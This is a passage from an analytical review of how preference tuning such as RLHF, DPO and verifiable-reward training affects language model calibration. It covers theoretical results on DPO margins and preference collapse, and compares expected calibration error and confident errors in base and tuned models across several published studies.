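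*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that DPO drives margins to infinity on facts the model doesn't know. The loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it further. This result holds for a pair with one fixed label.

It does not hold if raters disagree. If a share η of them prefers the first answer, the expected loss is

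η log(1 + exp(−*m*)) + (1 − η) log(1 + exp(*m*)).

If a fraction η of raters prefer the first answer, the slope of the expected DPO loss with respect to the margin *m* is 1/(1 + exp(−*m*)) − η. The slope is zero at the best margin, *m* = log(η/(1 − η)), which is 1.39 when 80% of raters prefer the first answer. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that the best margin is infinite only if η is exactly 0 or 1.

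Disagreement among raters keeps the margin finite, but the model can still become extremely overconfident, because the change in log-odds is the margin divided by β. With a β of 0.5, a margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds by 16, so two answers that started equally likely end up with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. With a β of 0.1, the same margin multiplies the odds by about a million.

Small samples can also hide the disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% when few people have judged the pair. With one rating per pair, it always looks like 100% or 0%, and three raters would all agree 52% of the time. When the labels for a pair are unanimous, the DPO optimum gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever the value of β. RLHF is partly protected because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.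 Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a variant, IPO, that uses the preference probability instead of its log-odds, so the change in the model's log-odds stays finite even when every rater agrees.

Training also stops long before the margin approaches infinity. The slope of the loss shrinks from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so later passes over the data have less effect. The network can't set each pair's margin separately, and opposite labels on similar pairs partly cancel. Huang and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes and tracked a related quantity, the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens. It rose from 3.61 (odds of about 37 to 1) after the first pass to 4.51 (about 91 to 1) after the tenth.

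The margin between the winning and losing answers can also grow while both become less likely, as Wills and colleagues note. If the winner falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the loser from 0.30 to 0.01, the ratio between them rises from 1.3 to 20, and the lost probability goes to answers that no rater compared. The theorem of Huang and colleagues also requires a link between the margin for two stored answers and certainty about the next token, which the DPO loss alone does not guarantee.

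DPO cannot fit some sets of preferences exactly, because it represents every comparison as a difference between two scores. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, scores that match both figures imply that 94% prefer A to C. If only 80% actually prefer A to C, the fitted model must misstate at least one of the three preferences, even with unlimited data. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network cannot remove the mismatch.

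### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it preference collapse when a tuned model virtually ignores minority preferences. In the simplest case, training has no penalty for diverging from the SFT model. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, the first has a slightly higher reward, so the model that maximizes reward gives it every time.

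The penalty prevents that outcome but can itself cause a collapse, because it carries over any imbalance in the SFT model. Suppose the SFT model favours the first of two answers by 99 to 1, while 73% of raters prefer the second. With a β of 1, the tuned model still gives the first answer 97% of the two answers' combined probability, even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

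Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see how often a model strongly favors one reply over the other. The starting models' relative preference within a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. Reply length may be the cause, since each additional token lowers the probability of the whole reply. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the standard penalty with one that rewards variety. At its optimum, an answer that 73% of raters prefer gets 73% of the probability.

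Matching raters in this way would still not make a model calibrated on a dose. If 73% of raters prefer one of two doses, 73% is the right confidence only if the majority is right in 73% of the cases where raters split that way. A model should represent the split itself on a matter of taste, but the split is only evidence, and sometimes poor evidence, of the correct answer to a calculation.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that the collapse extends to exam questions. In their account, a model tuned to concentrate on one answer in each training pair also puts nearly all its probability on one letter when given options A to D, whether or not that letter is correct. The formulas for RLHF and DPO don't establish this, because they describe only the prompts in the training set. The spread to new questions is a hypothesis about how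 networks generalize.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Verifiable-reward training doesn't use raters, but its usual reward works like the linear score and favours always giving the likeliest answer over giving answers in proportion to their chance of being right. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 30% chance, a model that gives them in those proportions has an expected reward of 0.58, while one that always gives the first has 0.70. Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning amplifies even slight advantages until the favoured answer is nearly certain. A KL penalty would stop this at the finite optimum derived above, so their argument fits best where developers leave the penalty out, as in the experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025).

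Kalai and colleagues apply a related argument to the decision whether to answer at all. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way, so a developer who selects models by their benchmark results will tend to select models that guess. Damani and colleagues make the same criticism of the training reward, which gives the same reward to a lucky guess as to a well-founded answer, and they add a Brier term to it.

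A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let a right answer earn one point, "I don't know" earn zero, and a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *q* of being right can expect

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, with 75% it is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), with 90% it is 9 and with 99% it is 99. The last of these would suit a task in which one wrong dose does as much harm as 99 right ones do good.

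Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that the same model can answer more questions at a 50% threshold and fewer at 99%. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model would score higher under some penalties for wrong answers and a bolder model under others, so a developer could not know which to build.

Their argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess and add that it is only 30% sure, and this would not change its score under right-or-wrong grading. The argument also has little bearing on preference tuning unless raters treat "I don't know" much as the benchmarks do, and some raters may prefer that answer to an invented one.

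### Effect size and stated confidence

These derivations don't predict how much confidence a particular product gains from tuning. In the two-answer example, an SFT probability of 0.70 rose to 0.86 with β = 1 and to 0.99998 with β = 0.1, and a real model's result also depends on its reward gaps, which vary from prompt to prompt. The formulas also assume that optimization runs perfectly to its end and that the network can set the probabilities for each prompt freely. In practice, developers stop earlier, and a change learned on one prompt affects the answers to others. The theory from Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or verifiable-reward training, but it doesn't rule it out. The size of any overconfidence has to be measured, as they and others have done in tuned models.

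Theory explains even less about stated confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues do not analyze. But the RLHF formula applies to whole replies, including any percentage in them, so it describes how such a percentage could change. Suppose the SFT model gives the correct dose and adds "80% sure" in 70% of its replies and "99% sure" in the other 30%. If the reward model scores the "99% sure" version higher by 1, then with a β of 0.5 the model writes "99% sure" 76% of the time. If the reward model instead scores the "80% sure" version higher by 1, the model writes "99% sure" about 5% of the time. The dose and its chance of being right are the same in both cases, and whether stated confidence rises or falls depends entirely on which version the raters preferred.

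## Released models compared before and after tuning

Researchers can look for an effect of tuning by giving a base model and its tuned version the same questions. Anthropic did this in 2022 with in-house research models and OpenAI did it in 2023 with GPT-4, and both found that the tuned version's token probabilities were less well calibrated. Later tests of open models have mostly found the same, but the size of the effect differs greatly between model families, and in one test some models were better calibrated after tuning.

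### Early tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic mainly studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest of these were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. In a quick extra experiment, they tested models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and found them very poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this, and the same temperature worked on three sets of questions.

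With two possible answers, a temperature of 2.5 brings 89% confidence back down to 70%, and 99.6% back down to 90%. Because one temperature worked on all three sets, RLHF seems to have mostly pushed the models' confidence toward the extremes without changing which answers they were more sure of. Recalibration can correct this. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature can't fix, and many released models now go through verifiable-reward training as well as preference tuning.

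The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and treated the model's probability for each of the four letters as a separate forecast. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions from professional and academic exams, the base and RLHF versions had nearly the same average accuracy.

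Scoring all four letters keeps the ECE of 0.074 low. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one letter every time and is right on 85% of questions. The letters it chooses are correct 15 percentage points less often than it predicts, and each letter it rejects is correct 5 points more often. With bins weighted by size, its ECE is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075. GPT-4's base model scored 86% on the whole of MMLU, so an ECE of 0.074 is compatible with near-total certainty in every answer.

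Post-training also improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI saw a large improvement after RLHF. The same training can therefore make a model more accurate on some questions while making its probabilities less reliable on others.

### Six open models with and without the chat format

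These early tests did not show whether the training or the prompt caused the change in calibration. People normally prompt a tuned model in a chat format, which marks the user's and the model's turns, and a base model in plain text. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two effects by testing six open models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with the chat format. In every condition they read the probabilities of A, B, C and D immediately after the word "Answer:".

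| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without chat | ECE, tuned with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
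| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

With the prompt held constant, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Most of the increase in ECE therefore comes from the tuned weights and would remain if users dropped the chat format.

Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 4B had almost the same ECE before tuning and very different ECEs after it. Tuned Gemma gets 42% of the questions wrong and its ECE is also 0.42, so it gives almost every answer nearly 100% confidence. A pharmacist who rechecked only its low-confidence answers would have almost none to recheck.

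A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, so a model can look better calibrated just because it makes fewer errors. Dividing ECE by the error rate adjusts for this. With the chat format, the ratios for the smaller and larger models are 0.54 and 0.53 for Llama, 0.89 and 0.82 for Qwen3, and 1.01 and 0.96 for Gemma. By this measure, size makes little difference within a family. The families differ much more, even though their base models were all fairly well calibrated, so the developers' training recipes probably matter more than model size.

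The average Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.232 even though accuracy rose. A constant forecast gives every answer the model's overall accuracy as its confidence. All six base models scored better than their constant forecasts, but with tuning and the chat format, only the two Llama models did. For the other four, a user would do better to assume average accuracy for every answer than to take the probabilities at face value. Recalibration might still make those probabilities useful, for instance if answers at 99.99% are right more often than answers at 99%. AUROC would help settle this, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report it for this test.

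The paper describes ECE and the Brier score as covering all four options, but the values are too high for that. A model that is right on 58% of questions could not have a four-option Brier score above about 0.35, but Gemma 3 4B's reported score is 0.416. The values are consistent with scoring only the chosen answer, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's 0.074.

The sample also seems to be small, at about 285 questions, since fifteen of the eighteen accuracies equal a whole number of right answers out of 285. With that many questions, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.04 or 0.05. Most of the base models may therefore be better calibrated than they look, and the rise of 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B is uncertain on its own. The rises for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B are much too large to be due to chance, and ECE rose in all six pairs.

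### Confidence in the model's own answers

Most users never see token probabilities, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, using P(True), a stated percentage, and a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For each MMLU question, they proposed each of the four options in turn and asked for the model's confidence in it. Three quarters of the proposed answers were therefore wrong, so a model that always replied "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75.

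They also varied where the proposed answer appeared. In one version it was in the model's own turn, as in a normal chat. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the answer. The average ECE across the six models was:

| Measure | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, answer in model's turn | Tuned, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
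| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Verbal scale | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Tuned models did worse than base models on all three measures, with or without the chat format. The base models' stated percentages were already unreliable, and tuning made them worse.

Models assigned more confidence to an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for the verbal scale. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They propose that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was sure of it. They point out that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result.

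The researchers wrote all four proposed answers into the model's turn, so on these questions the effect depends on the turn's label, not on who produced the answer. The plain text given to a base model has no such label. The two prompts also differ slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which may account for part of the gap.

The proposed remedy is to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask for a confidence there. It needs no retraining, and for P(True) it closes about half of the gap between the tuned and base models. But the confidences remain too high. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to 198–315% with the answer in the model's turn and 135–243% with it in the user's turn.

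Part of the improvement is also automatic, because moving the answer lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and when three quarters of the proposed answers are wrong, almost any reduction will improve ECE. The tests without answer options are therefore more informative. One of them, the closest to a dose calculation, used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with numeric answers. On that test, stated percentages averaged 10.1 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, and ECE was 0.080 higher. The difference in ECE was 0.241 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.003 for Qwen3 30B and 0.009 for Gemma 3 27B, so the nurse who pastes a dose into a new message might get a more realistic percentage from one model and almost the same percentage from another.

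The bias also appears in GPT-5.2, a commercial model. On MMLU, its stated confidence was 11.2 percentage points higher for answers in the model's turn, and its ECE was 0.087 higher. OpenAI does not release the base version of GPT-5.2, so this result shows the effect of the answer's position but not the effect of tuning.

### Harder questions and free-text answers

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven released models with their base models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Tuning raised accuracy in three pairs and lowered it in four, by at most about three points. Expected calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the tuned ones. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, tuning raised average confidence from around 40% to over 90%.

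Gemma 3 27B is in both this test and the one by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, the tuned model's average confidence is about 99% on MMLU, where it is right 74% of the time, and about 96% on MMLU-Pro, where it is right 48% of the time. The two teams used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but confidence fell by about three points while accuracy fell by 27. This is a serious fault for high-precision work, because users rely on a drop in confidence to notice that a question is harder than usual.

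*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also finds overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning, in models whose developers used different training data. The pattern extends beyond multiple-choice questions, since tuned models were often overconfident in the free-text tests by Nakkiran and colleagues.

The main exception comes from Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. They gave models 500 requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm, and had them write the matching label from a list of 60. Of eight pairs, the tuned model had a higher ECE in five and a lower one in three. Two of the three that improved were also in the MMLU-Pro test, where they had become much worse:

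| Model | MMLU-Pro, base | MMLU-Pro, tuned | Voice requests, base | Voice requests, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.173 | 0.066 |

How confidence was measured may explain some of this reversal. Ganesh and colleagues used the probability of the whole generated text, which they call an approximate measure. If the base models split their probability between several wordings of a label, tuning that concentrates it on one wording would reduce ECE by correcting underconfidence. The published figures can't confirm this because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Even so, the figures are evidence against assuming that a tuned model is worse calibrated on every task.

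The choice of uncertainty measure matters for tuned models in general. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* reports that calibration on many measures was significantly worse after instruction tuning. But on one of its question sets, every model, tuned or not, had an ECE of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure. A user with access to several measures may therefore find one that is well calibrated, if they have questions with known answers to test it on.

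### The limits of comparing released pairs

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from the GPT-4 result that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, and they blame developers for not measuring it. There is strong evidence that many released models have less reliable token probabilities than their base models. The evidence on the role of preference tuning is much weaker, because these comparisons cover all of post-training. Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" to mean any post-training. The three conditions in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test separate the effect of the chat format from that of the weights, but only checkpoints from between the training stages could show which stage changed calibration.

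A base model is also rarely practical for someone like the nurse, so a hospital would choose among tuned models. The difference between Llama and Gemma is more useful for that choice than the average loss of calibration from tuning, although MMLU scores can't show which would be better calibrated on doses.

Most of the before-and-after evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions, which suit base models well. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", their base models became much less accurate and less well calibrated, and even the largest was biased against choosing that option. A dose calculation has no list of options, so a base model's good calibration on MMLU may overstate how well calibrated it was for such work before tuning, and so how much calibration tuning could damage.

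## Experiments that isolate the preference step

Researchers can find out which stage of training changes a model's calibration by testing the checkpoints that an open developer saved between stages, or by training one model in several ways themselves. Preference tuning left expected calibration error (ECE) about the same in one such study, raised it in another and lowered it in a third, so the results appear to conflict.

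### An early study that found little harm from RLHF

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked the ECE of Meta's LLaMA-7B from base model to RLHF on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they used either Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They then ran RLHF on the Alpaca version, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers.

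SFT caused most of the increase in calibration error. Calibration usually got worse with each pass over the SFT data, and training on Alpaca worsened it more than training on OpenAssistant, perhaps because Alpaca's answers are more alike. Three subsequent passes of RLHF added no significant calibration error.

This result is weaker evidence that RLHF preserves calibration than it seems, because the RLHF run also used a different training method from the SFT run that harmed calibration. To save computing power, Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of extra ones, whereas the harmful SFT run changed all the weights. In their SFT experiments, LoRA protected calibration. ECE often changed by only about 0.001 during training with LoRA, while ordinary fine-tuning made it visibly worse. The difference between the RLHF and SFT runs could therefore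 come from LoRA.

### Confident errors at each stage of Tülu 3

Huang and colleagues tested the four public checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which started from Llama 3.1. They asked each one 22,267 trivia questions and counted the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The counts of right answers below come from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
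|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,445 | 63 | 4.2% |
| SFT | 2,950 | 258 | 8.0% |
| DPO | 4,741 | 621 | 11.6% |
| Verifiable rewards | 5,482 | 852 | 13.5% |

In a calibrated model, at most 5% of these answers would be wrong. Only the base model meets that standard. DPO added 363 confident errors, more than verifiable rewards (231) or SFT (195). SFT had the largest proportional effect, quadrupling the number of confident errors, while DPO roughly doubled it.

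Each stage also made the model confident in more correct answers, which would save a pharmacist some checking. But the share of wrong answers in the net increase in confident answers rose from 11% at the SFT stage to 17% at the DPO stage and 24% at the last stage.

These figures describe one developer's preference step, run with its own prompts and data, and do not show what the DPO objective would do on other data. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which compares public checkpoints of the related OLMo 2, warns that such comparisons "do not isolate the effect of an individual training objective".

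The DPO stage also improves accuracy, a benefit that a count of confident errors leaves out. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that Tülu 3.1, a later version, went from 66% accuracy after SFT to 82% after DPO on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Its accuracy also rose on the paper's other three benchmarks. A developer who skipped the stage to protect calibration would give up many right answers.

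### How far the counts can be trusted

Huang and colleagues define confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a measure that depends heavily on the length of the answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to the token that decides which name it writes, and 0.99 to every other token. Its confidence is 0.67 in a three-token answer but 0.96 in a 40-token answer, so the same doubtful guess counts as confident in the longer one.

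This matters for the paper's second series of checkpoints, which leads from Mistral-7B to a chat model called Zephyr. Confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. That fiftyfold increase is not a reliable measure of DPO's effect, because the SFT version answered in sentences of about ten tokens, whose ordinary words have many alternatives and pull the average down. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, the SFT version made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. The DPO version wrote about 30 to 40 tokens, so its figure depends as much on its prose as on its knowledge. Tülu's answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, which makes that series much better evidence.

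The prompts are another problem. In the paper's comparisons of base and tuned models, the base model saw an instruction and two example questions with answers. The tuned model saw the instruction in its chat format, without examples. To separate the format from the training, Huang and colleagues also gave tuned models the bare question. The numbers of confident errors were:

| Model | Base, with examples | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question |
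|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that the tuned weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts do not support this very well. With the bare question, the increase shrinks by about half for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The bare prompt does not match the base model's prompt either, because it lacks the instruction and the examples. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did hold the prompt constant, on multiple-choice questions, and found that the weights mattered much more than the format.

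The paper's accuracy results also contradict each other. In its main table, tuning lowered accuracy in all five model families, by 8 to 11 percentage points. Mistral-7B fell from 52% to 42%. In an appendix table on the same two question sets, tuning raised accuracy for every model listed. Mistral rose from 29% to 38% on one set and from 45% to 60% on the other. The counts of confident errors vary as well. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has 38 in the main table, 23 in the appendix and 63 in the Tülu series.

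Despite these problems, every version of the comparison shows many more confident errors after tuning. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 493 were real mistakes. For example, the tuned Mistral model gave 1851 as the founding year of the University of San Diego, with a confidence of 0.976, when the right answer was 1949. But the size of the increase is uncertain. For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning multiplied confident errors by 16 according to one table and by 29 according to the other.

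### One pass of DPO and ten

Huang and colleagues also ran DPO themselves, which makes the comparison cleaner because the starting model is known and the evaluation prompt stays the same. They took the released Mistral-7B, which was already tuned, and trained it for one pass over 3,000 pairs of answers judged by another AI model. Confident errors rose from 1,615 to 1,641, ECE rose from 0.357 to 0.378, and accuracy fell from 47.8% to 47.1%. This is a small change compared with the doubling at Tülu's DPO stage.

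Weakening the penalty, set by β, increased the number of confident errors, as DPO theory predicts. In a separate set of runs, a β of 0.05 gave 1,701 confident errors and a β of 0.2 gave 1,595, slightly fewer than before training. Only one of the trivia questions overlapped with the training pairs, so the sharpening spread to new questions, as Xiao, Hou and colleagues had supposed.

Longer training did much more damage. Confident errors reached 2,409 after eight passes, 49% more than at the start, and then fell to 2,137 after ten. Accuracy kept dropping, to 42.9%, and ECE was at its highest, 0.410, so the late fall in confident errors was not a recovery. The paper gives two ECE values for the model after one pass, 0.282 in this series and 0.377 elsewhere, so it is unclear how much of the 0.410 came from the later passes.

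The paper calls its ten passes over 3,000 pairs a stress test, and the results are weak evidence about what happens when a developer makes one pass over a large dataset. The effect also did not appear in every model, since Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth in the gap between its two most likely tokens.

To limit the damage, Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on the DPO margin. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, the loss stops falling, so training has no reason to push the two answers further apart. The ceiling is

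3.8 × exp(−*H*/log *V*),

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *H* is the entropy of the starting model's first token, which is higher when the model is less sure how to begin. The idea is to allow less sharpening where the starting model is uncertain.

After eight passes, the bounded version made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 for the unbounded version, and its accuracy was 47.6% rather than 43.8%. Its calibration still worsened, with ECE rising from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten. After a single pass, the bound prevented only 39 of 1,630 confident errors.

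The adjustment for uncertainty seems to make little difference. Mistral's average first-token entropy was 0.91, which lowers the ceiling only from 3.8 to about 3.5. In a pilot test on 2,000 questions, there were 142 confident errors with a fixed ceiling and 138 with the default adjustable one.

### What remains inside the model

A count of confident errors cannot show whether DPO has damaged resolution, because the wrong answers may still have slightly lower confidence than the right ones. Huang and colleagues looked for this difference among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The AUROC of the answer's probability fell from 0.61 before DPO to 0.56 after it, so the probability barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Another of their tables gives 0.66 for what appears to be the same starting model, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

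The model's internal activations still contained information that separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on those activations to tell the two apart. At the 24th of Mistral's 32 layers, the probes' AUROC was 0.78 for the base model and 0.79 after ten passes of DPO. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a consistent result. Its probes for truth made fewer errors on the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 than on the base model.

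Reinforcement learning can also change a model's output without a matching change in its internal state. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found that as a version of Olmo 3 learned to write code, its accuracy on a recall task fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, while a probe for the same information showed no clear trend. A hospital that runs an open model could therefore train a probe on dosing questions with known answers. Customers of a commercial model can't access its activations, so they would have to rely on methods that need only prompts or outputs. None of the five inference-time defences that Huang and colleagues tested removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping 97% of the right answers.

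### One model trained three ways

In a more controlled experiment, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a common algorithm for verifiable-reward training. Each version was trained for 1,600 steps on the same tasks: four kinds of multiple-choice or labelling questions, GSM8K, trivia with and without supporting documents, and judging whether an answer was right.

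For the labelling tasks they used the probability of the chosen label as the confidence. For arithmetic and trivia they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", a variant of P(True). The averages over seven tests were:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
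| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

In the paper's table, GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE compared with the starting model. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged, while DPO made it worse. According to the abstract, the two methods "degraded confidence reliability", but apart from the drop in AUROC after DPO, they look harmful only when compared with the SFT version.

According to Xie and colleagues, ECE fell because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near 100%, which narrowed the gap between them. This explanation fits five of the seven tests, on which DPO raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points and lowered ECE by 0.041. On the other two, both trivia tests, ECE improved even though accuracy fell slightly. The model's confidence on these tests still jumped from near zero to near 100%, but DPO moved the jump closer to the point where half the answers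 were right.

The fall in AUROC came almost entirely from GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. On the other six tests, AUROC rose on some, such as a sentence-completion test, and fell on others, but the average was 0.81 both before and after DPO.

GSM8K is the closest of the seven to a dose calculation, so the exception is important. The paper reports accuracy for each tenth of the answers, ordered by confidence. From these figures, one can calculate the effect of rechecking the least confident fifth of the 1,319 answers (262 of them) and correcting every error found.

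| Version | Errors before checking | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99 | 53 | 46 |
| SFT | 71 | 56 | 15 |
| GRPO | 77 | 49 | 28 |
| DPO | 82 | 30 | 52 |

DPO made the model more accurate and lowered its ECE on this test from 0.069 to 0.047. But after the same amount of checking, 52 errors remained, compared with 46 for the starting model, because the DPO model's confidence was less useful for finding them. That difference is small and could be due to chance, but the drop in the number of errors found, from 53 to 30, is less likely to be.

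The checker would also need the probabilities to many decimal places. When the answers were sorted by confidence and split into ten equal groups, the average confidence in every group except the lowest rounded to 100.0% for the starting, GRPO and DPO versions. The starting model's accuracy still rose from 84% to 99% across those nine groups, so ranking its answers by confidence was informative even though the rounded averages were identical. After DPO, accuracy in eight of the nine groups was between 93% and 96%, so the ranking provided little information about accuracy.

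### The limits of the three-way comparison

Qwen3 models finish training with GRPO, so the starting model was already overconfident before DPO. The experiment therefore cannot show how DPO would affect a calibrated SFT model, which is the usual starting point in pipelines such as Tülu's.

In every pair, the winning answer was the SFT label. For labelling and judging exercises, the losing answer was a wrong label chosen at random. For arithmetic and trivia solutions, it was an empty string, so the model could learn to win those pairs by writing anything. Because no rater compared two plausible answers, the experiment tests the DPO objective without the human preferences that usually come with it.

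The cause of the fall on GSM8K is unknown. The empty strings might explain why DPO did not teach the model to tell good arithmetic from bad, but they do not explain why the model got worse at this. The judging exercises did reward correct verdicts, and DPO with the same kind of pairs raised AUROC on trivia without documents from 0.829 to 0.851.

SFT's success in this experiment should be interpreted cautiously, because Zhu and colleagues found that SFT did the most damage. The two studies used very different training examples. Xie and colleagues trained on correct labels for the kinds of question in the test, including labels for whether the model's own answers were right. On such data, the SFT loss is a proper scoring rule for the same probability that the evaluation measures. Zhu and colleagues used Alpaca, whose general instructions and answers mostly train other probabilities.

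*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. SFT on task labels reduced ECE to about 0.07 on common-sense questions and about 0.04 on a content-moderation task. GRPO produced models that were about 3% more accurate on average but extremely overconfident.

Better calibration also made a confidence threshold easier to use. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of answers that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, since few answers had a confidence in between. With the SFT version, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a user could choose how many answers to check.

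### Whether a tuned model flags its own errors

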